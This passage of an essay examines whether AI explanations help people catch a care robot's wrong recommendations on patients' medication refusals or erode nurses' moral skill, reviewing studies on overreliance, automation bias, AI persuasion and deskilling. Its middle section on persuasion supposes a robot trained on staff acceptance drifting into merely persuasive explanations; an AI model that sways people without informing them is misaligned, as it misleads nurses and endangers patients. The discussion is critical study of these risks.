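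The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), even though participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. They increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed participants down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice, 63.9% when they also saw an explanation, and 66.9% when they saw both an explanation and separate advice for each type of input. But the groups differed only in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Overall, people rejected right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. If the groups were about the same size,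 these figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time. Participants would then have done better by always following it than any of the groups did.

Other forms of help have not done much better. In a visual reasoning task, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction, and that there were no significant differences among the kinds of support shown with it. People may also understand a model better without changing what they decide. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, who turned SHAP scores into short stories. People who read the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than those who saw the raw scores, but agreed with its decisions about as often.

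These experiments may underestimate what an explanation could do on a ward. Someone predicting a pupil's grade from a table can only check the explanation against that same table. If the robot's explanation mentions the patient's refusal, the nurse can ask the patient why she refused. The explanation could therefore help the nurse catch mistakes that no participant in these studies could catch, but only if she has time to go to the bedside.

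### Moral advice with and without reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether giving reasons changes how much moral advice influences people. Their 1,269 participants considered a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging whether pushing the stranger would be right, each participant read advice for or against it, with or without a supporting argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT, which had produced it, or to an unnamed moral advisor.

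When ChatGPT argued for pushing the stranger, 70% of participants thought it right to push him, compared with 27% when it argued against. When the same advice came without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. So the direction of the advice shifted judgments by 43 percentage points with an argument and 54 without one. The effect of adding an argument was not statistically significant. The results for the moral advisor were similar.

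Philosophers disagree about this dilemma, so the researchers could not mark answers as right or wrong. But ChatGPT gave different groups opposite advice, so if either answer is correct, it pushed one of the groups towards the wrong answer. Leaving out the argument would not have weakened this effect.

Participants found advice with an argument more plausible, rating ChatGPT's at 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6 compared with 3.29 without one, but they didn't follow it more often. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and look for a justification afterwards. Among participants whose judgement matched the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT considered the source less authoritative but the advice more plausible, although the wording was identical. This fits the idea that they were justifying a choice they had already made. However, many of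 them might have made the same judgement without advice, and the experiment had no group that received none.

The argument may also have made little difference to people because it contained little they didn't already know. Anyone who reads the dilemma can see that the choice is between five lives and one. But a nurse who reads that the robot discounts refusals from patients with dementia learns something she could not have worked out from the chart.

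Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas between self-interest and helping others to test whether people defer to a language model or change their minds because they have evaluated its reasons. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. In another experiment, the model first gave either sensible advice or advice that was inappropriate and irrelevant. This did not affect how much its later advice changed people's judgements. Landes and colleagues conclude that people consider each piece of advice separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

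If absurd reasons do put people off, then people read explanations at least closely enough to notice nonsense, which gives step 5 some support. A nurse would probably object if the robot recommended hiding a tablet in the soup because it was Tuesday. But language models rarely give reasons like that, and the robot's most dangerous mistakes would come with reasons that sound sensible.

### Informing and persuading

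An explanation informs a nurse if it helps her tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and merely persuades her if it makes her more likely to accept both. In the invented figures above, explanation B informs her and explanation A merely persuades her.

An explanation can be true without being informative. Suppose the robot lists only the considerations in favour of overriding a refusal. Every item could be true, but if the robot could produce an equally convincing list whenever its recommendation was wrong, the list would not help the nurse decide whether to trust this one. One test is to have the system argue for the opposite recommendation and see whether nurses find that argument just as convincing. ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem would fail this test, because it swayed people in both directions.

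Persuasion alone can be very effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy in text conversations. The people included competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could earn bonuses for success. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, it increased charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, relative to conversations unrelated to donating.

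The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

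This only appears to conflict with Krügel and colleagues' finding that arguments add nothing, because their participants read a few sentences about a simple dilemma, while Hackenburg and colleagues' participants typically spent about a quarter of an hour receiving facts about policies. The AI's advantage over people was also somewhat larger with listeners who knew less about the issue. A long explanation is therefore most likely to sway a nurse when it covers matters she doesn't know well, such as the pharmacology of a new drug, and such an explanation would also take her longest to check.

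The researchers instructed these AI systems to persuade, and nobody has told the care robot to do that. But a company might train its robot to write the explanations that staff accept most often, which would select for persuasiveness even if the company didn't intend it. It would do better to reward explanations that lead nurses to reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones. To do that, it would need cases in which somebody has already established which recommendations are wrong.

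The AI's effect on participants' opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, but an effect that fades over months would not help a patient whose nurse has one minute to decide.

Even telling people about a machine's faults can increase their trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants knew that an automated aid had made twice as many mistakes as they had. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more. A note on the nurse's screen saying that the robot sometimes misjudges patients with dementia could also increase her trust, if it made the robot seem well understood without helping her recognise when it was wrong.

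### What is wrong with automation bias

Overreliance is a pattern of results that can have different causes, including automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this bias, in which a person follows the machine without looking at available evidence that contradicts it, from a strong form, in which she considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A nurse who confirms the override without asking the patient why she refused shows the weak form. If the nurse hears about the dizziness and thinks it is a sensible reason to refuse, but still confirms the override because the robot is usually right, she shows the strong form.

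Explanations are more promising against the weak form because they can make contrary evidence easier to find. A nurse with the strong form already has that evidence, and an articulate explanation may only give her another reason to disregard it.

Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias.

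That conclusion seems hasty, because the experts may have reasoned the same way in the 29 cases where deferring helped. Whether someone is biased should depend on what she had reason to believe, not on how a single case turned out. Jovchevski and colleagues give a better example. A loan officer knows that his software was built on data with too few people who earn irregular incomes. He judges an applicant with an irregular income creditworthy, though without much confidence, and then accepts the software's contrary rating because it has worked well for him before. He is biased even if he is right to doubt himself, because he has a specific reason not to trust the software about this applicant.

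Jovchevski and colleagues see two things wrong with the strong form, apart from its consequences. It can compromise the person's autonomy. A nurse who firmly believes that a refusal is sensible and overrides it anyway is acting against her own judgement. They concede that this argument fails if she is unsure and trusts the robot more than herself. But if she repeatedly gives up correct judgements for the robot's wrong ones and never trusts it any less, she may no longer be able to revise her beliefs as an autonomous person should. The hospital can contribute to this by making nurses justify every disagreement with the robot in writing while letting them agree with one click. They may then stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

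The strong form also interferes with a duty to the patient. Hospitals keep a person in charge of serious decisions so that somebody considers the reasons for and against each one. A nurse who follows the robot because it is usually right has a reason to trust it, but she hasn't considered why this patient should take this medicine. Jovchevski and colleagues think the nurse may still follow the recommendation, provided that she has weighed it against what she knows.

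This appears to conflict with Enoch's view that people should defer to an adviser who judges better than they do. The conflict mostly disappears when the nurse has information the robot lacks, such as the patient's dizziness, because the robot's track record is then a poor guide to this case. If the nurse and the robot have the same facts but weigh them differently, Enoch's argument is stronger and the charge of bias is weaker.

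Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. A nurse who has to handle twenty refusals in an evening may overrely on the robot without being biased. In that case the hospital should hire more nurses before it tries to correct how its current nurses think.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

For people who do have time to think, Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools that make it harder to accept a machine's recommendation passively. They argue for these tools but do not test them.

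A reflection machine asks the user questions about a recommendation. It might ask the nurse why the robot recommended an override, what else could explain the refusal, or what the record might have left out. Jovchevski and colleagues think that because the machine doesn't offer answers, people are less likely to defer to it than to an ordinary adviser. This is plausible, but questions can mislead too. If the machine asked only about the missed doses, the nurse would go back to the chart instead of to the patient. Nurses might start typing the same reply every evening, so Jovchevski and colleagues want the follow-up questions to vary with what the user writes.

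Reflection machines resemble cognitive forcing, so they may have the same drawback. They make people think more about every recommendation, including the good ones, and Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that people would then reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. A hospital could limit the machine's questions to decisions that are serious and hard to reverse.

In 2025, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed designing systems around defeaters, which are reasons the system displays for doubting or rejecting a particular output. An undercutting defeater, such as a warning that the medicine chart has gaps, casts doubt on the basis of a recommendation. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion. For example, the system might show the nurse that a doctor assessed the patient last month and found her able to decide about her own medicines. Jovchevski and colleagues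 consider rebutting defeaters better suited to countering automation bias because they show the user the contrary evidence.

In the earlier calculation, a defeater raises the nurse's estimate of the chance that this recommendation is wrong, so checking it seems more worthwhile. This helps only if defeaters appear more often with wrong recommendations than with right ones. If every recommendation comes with one, nurses will learn to ignore them. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave the right number of defeaters to further research.

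Defeaters also depend on what the system has on record, so it can't display the patient's dizziness as a reason against the override if nobody has entered it. A reflection machine could still prompt the nurse to say whether the patient gave a reason for refusing, and a nurse who didn't know would have to go and ask her.

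## Whether explanations can slow the loss of moral skill

Suppose a nurse has the time and the will to examine the robot's explanations. Every evening she reads why it recommends accepting or overriding each refusal, compares its reasons with what she knows about the patient, and rejects the recommendations that are poorly supported. She is not overrelying on the robot, but she could still lose the skill she would need to judge refusals well if it broke down. Step 5 also implies that her reading preserves this skill, which doesn't follow. Just as a theatre critic can examine performances carefully for twenty years without learning to act, the nurse can examine the robot's recommendations carefully without staying able to judge refusals on her own.

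### Reading reasons and producing them

A nurse who decides alone whether to respect a patient's refusal starts without a list of considerations. She sees the patient grip the bed rail while standing up, asks why, and hears about the dizziness. She realises that this is a reason to respect the refusal, weighs it against the danger of another missed dose, and decides. If a doctor objects, she has to defend her decision.

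A nurse with a reason explanation on her screen gets most of this ready-made. She still has to check whether each consideration is true and relevant, and whether the robot has given it a sensible weight, which exercises her judgement to some extent. She practises noticing things only if she looks for what the explanation leaves out, and a tidy list of four considerations doesn't prompt her to do that. The explanation probably exercises her feelings even less, because it is easier to stay calm when reading about a refusal than when hearing a frightened woman's voice. She also gets little practice in standing by her own judgement, because she needs to do that only when she disagrees with the robot. If the robot is right in 98% of refusals, she should have good reason to disagree in about ten out of 500.

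When the nurse reads the screen, she mainly practises following an explanation, which is one of the abilities that make up moral understanding on Hills's account. To practise the others, she has to produce something herself, such as a reason that isn't on the screen or a verdict she reaches before seeing the robot's.

### A simple model of practice

A small calculation shows how this difference could matter over time. Let a nurse's skill, s, be a number between 0 (none) and 1 (as good as practice can make her). Each time she judges a refusal herself, she gains a fraction g of the skill she still lacks. Each time the robot judges it for her, she loses a fraction d of the skill she has. If she judges a share p of all refusals herself, her skill stops changing when the average gain equals the average loss:

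gp(1 − s) = d(1 − p)s

Solving for s gives the level at which her skill settles:

s = gp ÷ (gp + d(1 − p))

With the invented values g = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the nurse's skill settles at 0.18 if she judges 10% of refusals herself. If explanations prompt her to judge 30%, it settles at 0.46. If they reassure her so much that she judges only 5%, it settles at 0.10. In this model, explanations help only if they raise p, and they do harm if they lower it. The harm is a real possibility, since in experiments on overreliance, explanations often led people to follow a machine more, whether it was right or wrong.

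The final level depends only on the ratio of g to d, but the speed of the change depends on their size. With these values, a nurse who judges 10% of refusals would get halfway to her final level in about twelve refusals, which is implausibly fast. If both values were a hundred times smaller, getting halfway to the same level would take about 1,260 refusals, or 63 evenings with twenty refusals each. An hour-long experiment could then miss the loss completely, however large it eventually became.

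The model also assumes that a nurse gains no skill from reading explanations. Suppose instead that reading an explanation without judging the case herself gives her a tenth of the skill she would gain by judging it, while she still loses skill on that case at the old rate. With p at 10%, her skill now settles at 0.30 instead of 0.18, because she reads nine explanations for every refusal she judges. Even if the explanations also reduced p to 5%, her skill would settle at 0.23. A defender of step 5 therefore only has to claim that reading reasons builds some skill, not that it builds nearly as much as producing them.

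### What people learn from explained advice

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured what people learn from a machine's explanations while making a decision. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of some nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutritional fact, such as avocados being high in fat, mattered in three questions. One tested whether people already knew the fact, one came with help, and one tested whether they had learned it. The learning score is roughly the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, so someone who went from 50% to 67% correct would score 0.34.

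In one experiment with 251 people, a simulated "Meal Assistant" gave a recommendation and an explanation together. People chose better while they had this help, but they did not learn significantly more from it. Their learning score was 0.21 for facts on which they had help and 0.19 for facts on which they heard only whether their answer was right. Another 268 people had to choose before they saw the recommendation and the explanation, and they also learned no more with help (0.12) than without it (0.16). A further 221 people got only the explanation and had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured. They learned more with the explanation (0.34) than without help (0.14), and a replication confirmed the difference.

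People learned something from the same sentence about avocados when they needed it to reach an answer, but almost nothing when the answer came with it. In terms of the model, reading an explanation had almost no value when a recommendation appeared beside it. The assistant was always right, so bad explanations can't have been the reason. The layout may have played a part, since arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise.

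People also learned well, with scores of 0.32 to 0.35, when they answered without help, then read the same explanation and found out whether they were right. Those who chose before seeing the assistant's advice read the explanation at the same point, but with it they saw only a recommendation from a machine they believed was sometimes wrong. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that they may have taken the explanation less seriously for that reason, or simply accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the explanation. A nurse on the ward cannot find out at once whether she judged a refusal correctly, so it is encouraging that people learned from explanations alone, without such feedback.

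But they learned facts, and a test a few minutes later can't show how long they remembered them. The fact about avocados is also nearly enough to decide which meal has more fat, whereas deciding whether to override a refusal takes more than knowing that two doses were missed. A nurse who got only the robot's reasons would have more left to work out than these participants did, which would give her more practice and more chances to make mistakes.

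Explained advice can also take up time that people would otherwise spend practising. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) had people learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant without telling them its rules or even the goal. For thirty minutes, 44 participants could ask a computer or a humanoid robot what it would do next and why, while another eleven had no help. The researchers expected the people with help to learn more, but the self-taught group did better on a final test than three of the four groups with help, mainly on questions about why someone would take a certain action in a given situation. During training, the self-taught participants had taken more actions and produced more energy, but also damaged the plant more often.

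Each group had only eleven people, and the researchers tested the computer groups in Germany and the others in Italy. No group got suggestions without explanations, so any harm may have come from the suggestions. The self-taught participants decided faster, partly because they had no spoken answers to listen to, and the extra practice they got in the same half-hour may explain the result. If so, explanations can reduce practice even for people who don't trust the machine too much. The advice in the paper's title is also easier to follow with a simulated power plant than with patients.

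Whether explanations can slow the loss of moral skill depends largely on what people want from the machine. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming tool they had never used. Half of them had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards, without the chatbot, this half averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most to catch a machine's mistakes. The chatbot didn't make people significantly faster on average, although everyone who had it finished and four of the 26 without it did not.

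Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the chatbot by how they had used it:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and repair their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
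| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who used the chatbot to understand the task scored about as well as people who had no chatbot, and only two people scored much better. These groups are tiny, and curious programmers may ask more questions and learn more anyway. Asking for an explanation at some point did not protect people. Of the 25 people whose recordings survived, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and the group as a whole still did worse.

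A nurse who confirms an override and then questions the robot until she understands its reasons resembles the two programmers with the highest scores, while one who confirms it and moves on resembles the four who had the chatbot write everything. The hospital's records would show the same confirmation for both nurses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general problem, because companies can learn much more from their data on AI use about how people apply existing skills than about whether they are acquiring new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale, so their results don't prove that AI is eroding skills across society.

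### Telling people how they use the machine

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested messages that told people about their own use of a machine, whereas the robot's explanation tells the nurse about the robot. In the experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then solved six problems without help. Most had a chatbot during practice, which offered guidance and gave the full answer only if asked. After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how much of the work they had left to the chatbot, what that meant for their own practice, and what to watch for in the next problem. The message did not tell them to ask for less help. Psychologists call such messages metacognitive feedback because they concern a person's own thinking.

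With the feedback, the odds that someone asked for a full answer were about half as high (odds ratio 0.47). The feedback seems to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking. People who had just asked for a full answer did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without. The odds of solving a test problem were about 1.5 times as high with feedback, but the evidence for this is weaker because the 95% confidence interval (0.98 to 2.33) just includes no effect. The result counts as significant because Maier and colleagues had committed in advance to testing only for an improvement.

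Among the people who practised under otherwise normal conditions, those who had the chatbot without feedback solved 62% of the test problems, those who had it with feedback solved 67%, and those who never had a chatbot solved 65%. At best, the feedback made up for the harm the chatbot did to their performance, and even that harm is uncertain, because the gap between 62% and 65% could easily be chance. Maier and colleagues think the chatbot did little harm because people had to deliberately ask for a full answer, and fewer than 40% of those without feedback or special rewards ever did.

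The researchers also tried rewarding effort. Some participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used the chatbot only for guidance or not at all, but one point if they had asked for the full answer. These participants used the chatbot less but did no better on the test. Similarly, if a hospital praised nurses for consulting the robot less, they might give up its useful hints along with its answers.

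A hospital could copy the feedback instead. The screen might show a nurse that she has confirmed the last fifteen overrides without opening a patient's record. Nobody needs to know which overrides were right, or why the robot recommended them, to write such a message, so it is easier to get right than a faithful reason explanation. But all fifteen recommendations may have been sensible, and a nurse who reads the same message every evening for a year may stop noticing it.

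### What is known about moral judgement

The experiments on meals, power plants, code and fractions used tasks with right answers, and none involved a moral decision. The closest evidence about later, unaided moral judgement comes from the two experiments in which chatbots changed people's moral opinions for at least two weeks, but in both, the researchers asked about the same cases again. Someone who has come to understand why it is wrong to promote an incompetent relative should also judge a new case of favouritism better, and asking her about the old case again can't show whether she does.

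Teng and colleagues also asked how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. Right after the conversations, people's answers had shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction. Two weeks later this overall shift had disappeared, although people did want harsher punishment for acts that the chatbot had argued for judging more strictly. But their ratings of how immoral the acts were had stayed where the chatbot had moved them. Perhaps people had adopted a verdict without understanding much of the reasoning behind it. However, Teng and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings, and they regard punishment as a separate kind of judgement. Their experiment shows that a conversation with a machine can change what people think once they are alone again, which is necessary for teaching them anything, but it doesn't show whether such a conversation can make them better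 at judging.

### Whether the remedy takes the skill it should preserve

When the robot explains that it is discounting a patient's refusal because she has dementia, a nurse with good judgement objects and asks the patient for her reasons, which exercises the abilities that step 5 is supposed to preserve. A nurse whose judgement has faded sees nothing wrong and confirms the decision. If people need moral skill to get any practice from an explanation, explanations can't help those who have lost the skill or beginners who never had it. Robbins's objection about control has a similar structure, but here the problem gets worse over time, because each year of easy confirmations leaves the nurse less able to use the next explanation.

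Krügel and colleagues come close to this circle when they look for a remedy against chatbots' moral advice. They conclude that people need ethical literacy as well as digital literacy, and expect those with firm moral convictions to rely on chatbots less. That may be true, but someone with enough ethical literacy to resist bad advice already has much of the skill that the advice endangers. (Firm convictions are also no guarantee of good judgement, since a stubborn nurse will resist good advice too.)

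Some results suggest that this kind of help goes to those who need it least. When Gajos and Mamykina gave people explanations alone, those who enjoy effortful thinking scored 0.39 on learning and the rest scored 0.26, although the two groups learned about equally from ordinary feedback. In the fractions experiment, people who were less confident in their ability asked for full answers more often. However, people who enjoy effortful thinking or feel confident are not necessarily more skilled, and Maier and colleagues found no sign that their feedback worked better for confident people.

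The best reply to the objection is that explanations can teach. People can often see why a consideration matters even when they would never have thought of it themselves. A new nurse may not think to check whether a patient with dementia understands this particular medicine, but after reading an explanation that mentions it, she may see why it matters and check with the next patient. Children learn a good deal of morality this way, from adults whose reasons they could not have worked out. Judging an explanation takes some skill, but less than judging the case without one, so a beginner can start with the skill she has and improve.

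This breaks the circle only if the explanations are good. An experienced nurse would reject the sentence about dementia, but a beginner may learn from it that a diagnosis is enough to decide the matter, and then repeat the robot's mistake with patients the robot never sees. Because the Meal Assistant never made a mistake, the experiments with it can't show what people learn when some of the explanations are wrong. Beginners can't tell good explanations from bad ones, so someone else has to check the explanations for them.

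Experienced nurses could do this by collecting fifty of the robot's past explanations, including bad ones, and discussing them with beginners who have first judged the cases themselves. This would resemble the version of the nutrition experiment in which people answered, heard whether they were right and read an explanation, except that colleagues would have to replace the answer key. It would work for as long as the experienced nurses kept judging refusals themselves.

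Experienced nurses have less to learn from the robot's reasons. Their skill is at risk because they no longer decide cases themselves, and an explanation reduces that risk only when it makes them work through the case again.

### Other ways to keep people in practice

If reading reasons beside a recommendation teaches people so little, the hospital could remove the recommendation. The robot would list the missed doses, the danger of another one and the patient's refusal, and the nurse would have to decide. This is the closest match to the condition in which Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned. They also chose well while they had the explanations, but their task was easier. With the error rates assumed earlier, giving up the robot's verdicts would lead to up to 40 extra mistakes in 500 refusals, and fewer if its reasons improved the nurses' decisions. Deciding would also take longer,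 and two more minutes for each of twenty refusals would add forty minutes to an evening. A nurse who sees four considerations in favour of an override might still guess what the robot would have recommended.

Alternatively, the nurse could judge first and see the robot's recommendation afterwards, which is one technique of cognitive forcing. This takes longer but probably reduces accuracy very little, because she can still correct herself. In the nutrition experiment, people's final choices were clearly better than their first ones. They learned nothing extra from the explanation that followed, but that may not matter to an experienced nurse, who wants to keep a skill rather than learn a new fact. In the model, judging first could raise p almost to 1. But a nurse who knows that the robot's answer is coming might enter the first thing that occurs to her, which would give her no more practice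 than confirming does. Asking her to write down one reason would make this harder, but would take another minute.

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, which asks people questions about a moral problem instead of answering it for them. It might ask the nurse what the patient said, and whether she would override the same refusal from someone without dementia. Like the reflection machines that Jovchevski and colleagues recommend, it would require her to give reasons, and she might go back to the bedside to check what the patient said. Answering these questions exercises more of her moral skill than reading an explanation does.

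The evidence on Socratic assistants comes from teaching and is mixed. Richardson and colleagues report that pupils in a study by Bastani and colleagues scored 17% lower after practising with an unrestricted chatbot, while a version that gave hints and withheld answers largely avoided this harm. But in a small study that they also cite, a chatbot that answered people's questions led to better results on an immediate test than a Socratic one, because most users of the Socratic chatbot stopped engaging with it. In a two-year school trial, a tutor designed to coach pupils brought only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software. A tired nurse at the end of her shift may have even less patience than a pupil for a machine that answers every question with another question. Conversation is also slow, so a Socratic assistant is better suited to a weekly discussion of difficult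 cases than to twenty refusals in an evening.

The most direct way to raise p is to have nurses decide some refusals without the robot. Raising p from 10% to 30% would give nurses 100 more decisions out of every 500. At the same error rates, they would get 10 of those wrong and the robot would have got 2 wrong, so the extra practice would add 8 mistakes. The robot would still decide 350 refusals and get 7 wrong. Even if the nurses' better judgement let them catch all 7, there would be one more mistake than before. On these figures, catching the robot's ordinary mistakes can't make up for the mistakes that unaided practice adds.

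Practice could still be worthwhile as a kind of insurance. If a faulty update made the robot wrong about 20% of refusals, it would get 70 of those 350 wrong, and nurses who noticed could prevent far more harm than their practice had caused. The hospital can also reduce the harm from practice. A nurse could decide a refusal alone, the robot could check her decision before anyone acts on it, and a colleague could look at the cases where they disagree. The practice would then mostly take up staff time rather than cause mistakes. Enoch could object that some patients would still bear a risk for the sake of a nurse's skill. Teaching hospitals already accept such risks when they let trainees operate under supervision, because later patients will need surgeons too, but they don't let a beginner practise on the most dangerous operation.

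In some cases even a little practice isn't worthwhile. An emergency in a self-driving car leaves no time for it, and a decision that follows a fixed rule, like the insulin threshold, offers hardly any practice. Where a wrong decision could kill a patient and the robot is known to judge such cases much better, nurses should practise on past cases instead. A refusal of an afternoon bath is better suited to practice on the ward, because a nurse who misjudges it can usually correct the mistake the next day.
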